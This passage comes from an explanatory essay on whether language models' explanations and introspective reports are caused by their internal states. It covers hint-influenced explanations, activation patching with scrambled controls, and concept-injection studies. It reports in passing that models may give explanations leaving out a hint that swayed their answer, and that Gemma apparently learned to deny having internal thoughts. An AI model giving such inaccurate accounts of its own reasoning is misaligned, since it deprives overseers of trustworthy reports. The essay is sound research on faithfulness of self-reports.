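If an expert's hint influenced a model's answer, an explanation that leaves out the hint is a poor account of why the model gave that answer. But the omission doesn't show whether the hint also influenced the explanation. The model might have written a justification from the answer alone, or the hint might have shaped the wording without being mentioned. Telling these apart requires looking inside the model as it starts to explain.

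Eftekharizadeh tried three methods. In the first, he looked for a few components that carried most of the hint's effect on the explanation. The candidates did not differ enough from random components of the same kinds to pass the threshold he had set. In the second, he copied internal states from the answering stage into the explaining stage. This moved the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on his scale. As a control, he copied states from a run in which the expert had named a different option, and these moved the probabilities by 0.189, so almost any transplanted state would apparently have had a similar effect.

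### The scrambled-label control

In the third and most promising method, Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the model's activations that indicated which option the expert had named. The directions he found predicted more than 90% of the variation between hints in every model. He then erased the activation along such a direction, or replaced it with its value from a run with a different hint, and measured the effect on the first word of the explanation. On his scale, 1 is the effect of changing the hint in the prompt itself.

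In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the direction had an effect of 0.0028, or 0.28% of that. The effect is tiny but clearly different from zero, and larger than that of random directions chosen to match the typical shape of the model's activations. Many researchers would have stopped there and concluded that the explanation uses the hint.

Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control. For each question used to fit the directions, he shuffled the labels of the options, so that a change from A to B might enter the calculation as a change from D to C. He left the activations unchanged and ran the same fitting procedure. The resulting direction should carry no information about which option the expert named, but it still reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Most of the hint's apparent influence therefore came from something else that the procedure picks up.

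The rule, which he had fixed before looking at the test data, used the ratio

R = |effect of the scrambled or random direction| / |effect of the real direction|

A result passed only if the real effect was distinguishable from zero, the upper end of the confidence interval for R was below 0.5, and the control's own effect was close to zero. Qwen3-1.7B showed no clear effect. Qwen3-8B showed one, about 0.01% of the size of the natural effect, but the result did not pass.

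A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh swapped the direction's value instead of erasing it, with an effect of about 0.05%. But the swap altered the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random control, which might explain its larger effect. Changing the hint from X to another option while the answer stays at X also changes whether the expert agrees with the answer, so the model could have been responding to the disagreement without using the expert's exact choice. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass along with both problems and does not adjust the rule.

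He is right to insist that a failure in this study means "not established". Each test edited one direction at one position, and the hint could have acted through a different direction, a non-linear code or another part of the network. The expert's sentence was also still in the prompt, directly available to the explaining stage, so an edit at a single later position was unlikely to remove much of its influence. A checker who records such a failure as "ungrounded" would be treating an unsuccessful search as evidence that no causal link exists.

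### Reporting an injected concept

Another way to avoid causal bypassing is to create a state unrelated to the report the model should give. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then added the resulting pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

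Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials when a concept was injected at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injection before mentioning the concept, and also named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

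A model's claim to detect an injected thought is better evidence of grounding than its naming the concept. Adding a pattern for "bread" might well make a model say "bread" without any self-knowledge, but the idea of bread has no connection with the idea of having received an injection. Morris and Plunkett originally thought this ruled out causal bypassing. A commenter on their post objected that the injection might make the model more likely to mention the concept, and that claiming to detect a thought is an easy way to do so. Lindsey then changed the question to let the model talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. That weakens the objection, though Morris and Plunkett now accept that the experiment might not rule out causal bypassing.

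Other models have done worse, at least without special training. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal states of eight models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked whether anything had changed. The models scored 0.5007 on a measure of how often a real change would be rated higher than a sham one, where 0.5 is guessing. A simple classifier detected the changes from the same activations with 75% to 96% accuracy in the two models he tested this way, and a model fine-tuned to report the changes was almost perfect. So the activations contained the information, but the untrained models' answers did not reflect it. One untrained model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, but was less confident in it after a real change.

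### Two studies of the mechanism

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how an injection leads Gemma3-27B, a Google model, to report it. At their main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections, with no false alarms. They found features in later layers, called gates, that push the model towards answering "No" by default. Many weaker features in earlier layers respond to injections and suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to the values they would have had without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' suppressed values into runs without an injection, the model wrongly reported one up to 25% of the time.

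This comes close to demonstrating grounding directly, because the researchers changed the steps between the state and the report, and the answer changed accordingly. The evidence applies only to the claim that a thought is present. Naming the concept depends mostly on different mechanisms in later layers, so "I detect a thought" and "about bread" need separate checks.

The ability to tell whether a thought had been injected came from training after the model had learned to predict text. Before that training, Gemma claimed to detect a thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo, another model, whose intermediate versions are public, the ability appeared when developers trained it to prefer some responses over others. Later training can also hide the ability. At a weaker injection strength, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8% when the researchers removed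 the internal direction behind its refusals, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The researchers think Gemma had learned to deny having thoughts.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". This task doesn't need another model to grade free-form answers. In each of three models, they found two groups of attention heads: gate heads, which affect whether the model reports a position, and router heads, which affect which position it reports.

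The most telling test combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' injection position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' in 3% to 5%. The reported position therefore depends on a specific internal signal, as grounding requires.

The rates in these studies are hard to compare, because each counts something different as a success.

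| Study | Model | Success after an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% (detected and named) | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma3-27B | About 39% (detected) | 0% |
| Zou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 54% (right position) | 11% |
| Zou and colleagues | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 44% (right position) | 37% |
| Zou and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | 66% (right position) | 12% |

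The three studies also tested models under favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues used only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials, and all three studies chose layers and strengths that worked well. This may partly explain why models of similar size did no better than chance in Ferrara's experiments.

### What the model has detected

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that the models are detecting interventions at all. The models they tested could not reliably distinguish tampering with their internal states from manipulation of the input text. They conclude that the models may be detecting anomalies of any kind. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly inside oneself can still be introspection if the report depends on the anomaly in the right way.

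Both can be right, depending on what the report says. "Something unusual is going on" may be based on a general anomaly signal. "Someone has injected a thought" is more specific because it distinguishes tampering from odd text. A model that cannot tell these apart has no basis for that distinction beyond the experimenter's question.

Locating an injection may also be easier than it looks. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered the internal representation of one of nine sentences in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model and trained a classifier to find it from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the classifier found the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model performed at chance (11.1%). By the end of that training, the model had reached 89.6%. But the classifier reached 37.2% even on a network with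 random weights. The network's architecture evidently spreads traces of a strong injection, even without training. A model can learn to report such a trace without being able to report anything else about its computation.

These experiments show that some reports about internal states are caused by those states. They are no reason to trust the same model's explanation of how it did a sum, because the state it describes there is part of an ordinary calculation, not a conspicuous pattern that experimenters inserted.

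### Training models on interpretability results

If models don't describe their own mechanisms well by default, researchers can try to teach them to. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on three kinds of question, using the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers.

1. What does this feature respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The researchers gave the model the feature's direction as if it were a word in the prompt.
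2. What would happen if we patched an activation? The text might be "Paris is the capital of", with an activation from the same sentence about Rome, and the model has to predict whether the answer changes and to what.
3. What would happen if we removed part of the prompt? Here the prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint, much like Eftekharizadeh's.

After training, Qwen3-8B gave fully correct predictions for 64% of patching experiments, up from 5%, and for 83% of the questions about hints, up from 9%. Before training, it said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen questions for which this happened about half the time.

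Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to answer the same questions about Qwen. It got 54% right on patching and 58% on hints. They conclude that a model has privileged access to its own computations, because it learns to explain them better than another model does. On the first task, a Llama model describing its own features reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores with only 0.8% of the training examples.

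However, training changes the model that gives the explanations but not the model being explained, so the trained Qwen is, strictly speaking, describing itself as it was before training.

### Introspection or a learned translation

The more generous reading is that training connects information the model already has to words it can already use. Ferrara's results make this plausible, since his models had the information without reporting it. Macar and colleagues found that adding one trained vector to Gemma raised its detection of concepts outside the training set by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. They think the vector mostly made the model more likely to report what it could already detect. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), Rivera and Africa similarly trained a 7-billion-parameter model to name injected concepts that were not used in training.

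The other reading is that the model has learned to translate. In the feature task, an experimenter extracts a direction and gives it to the model, which puts it into words. Similar models can do this for each other. Llama-3-8B described the features of its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as the successor did, scoring 77% against 76% as judged by another language model. Qwen3-8B scored 70%. A much larger Llama model scored 64% when it had to learn the correspondence between the two sets of activations from scratch, and 74% when the researchers first trained a mapping between them. Accuracy seems to depend on sharing an internal code with the model being explained, so a model that describes its own features may be using a skill that also works on other models.

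The feature descriptions seem better read as translation. They are still grounded, because a different direction would lead to a different description. But the experimenter supplied that direction, and the model has not shown that it could find it in itself while doing something else.

The questions about hints are better evidence for introspection because the model receives only text, not an internal state. Its lead over the other model is also largest on these questions, at 25 points. Yet the model may be predicting its answer by working through the question again as if the hint were absent. It would be good at this because it is nearly the same network as the one whose answer it predicts. Its report would then come from rerunning the process, as when a person asked how she would vote imagines herself in the booth. The other model also came from a different family, so a more closely related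 model might have done just as well.

Training on interpretability results can also make causal bypassing worse, because it directly rewards correct descriptions however the model arrives at them. Rubin and colleagues cite work by Tang and others, which found that accurate self-reports can rely on information that is only correlated with the state, and that training on interventions reduces this reliance, presumably because an intervention can change the state without changing the correlated information.

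If researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on its own attribution graphs, it would probably learn to report that it combined a rough estimate with a last digit. That would be more accurate than "carried the 1", but it could still be a learned description that the computation didn't cause. Researchers could test this by suppressing the last-digit path while the model works out 36+59, keeping 95 in the conversation as its answer, and then asking how it got there. The suppression should end before the explanation begins, so that it can't directly affect the wording. If the model still reports using the last digit, it is probably repeating what it learned in training. If it no longer does, and equally large changes elsewhere don't have this effect, the path helped cause the report.
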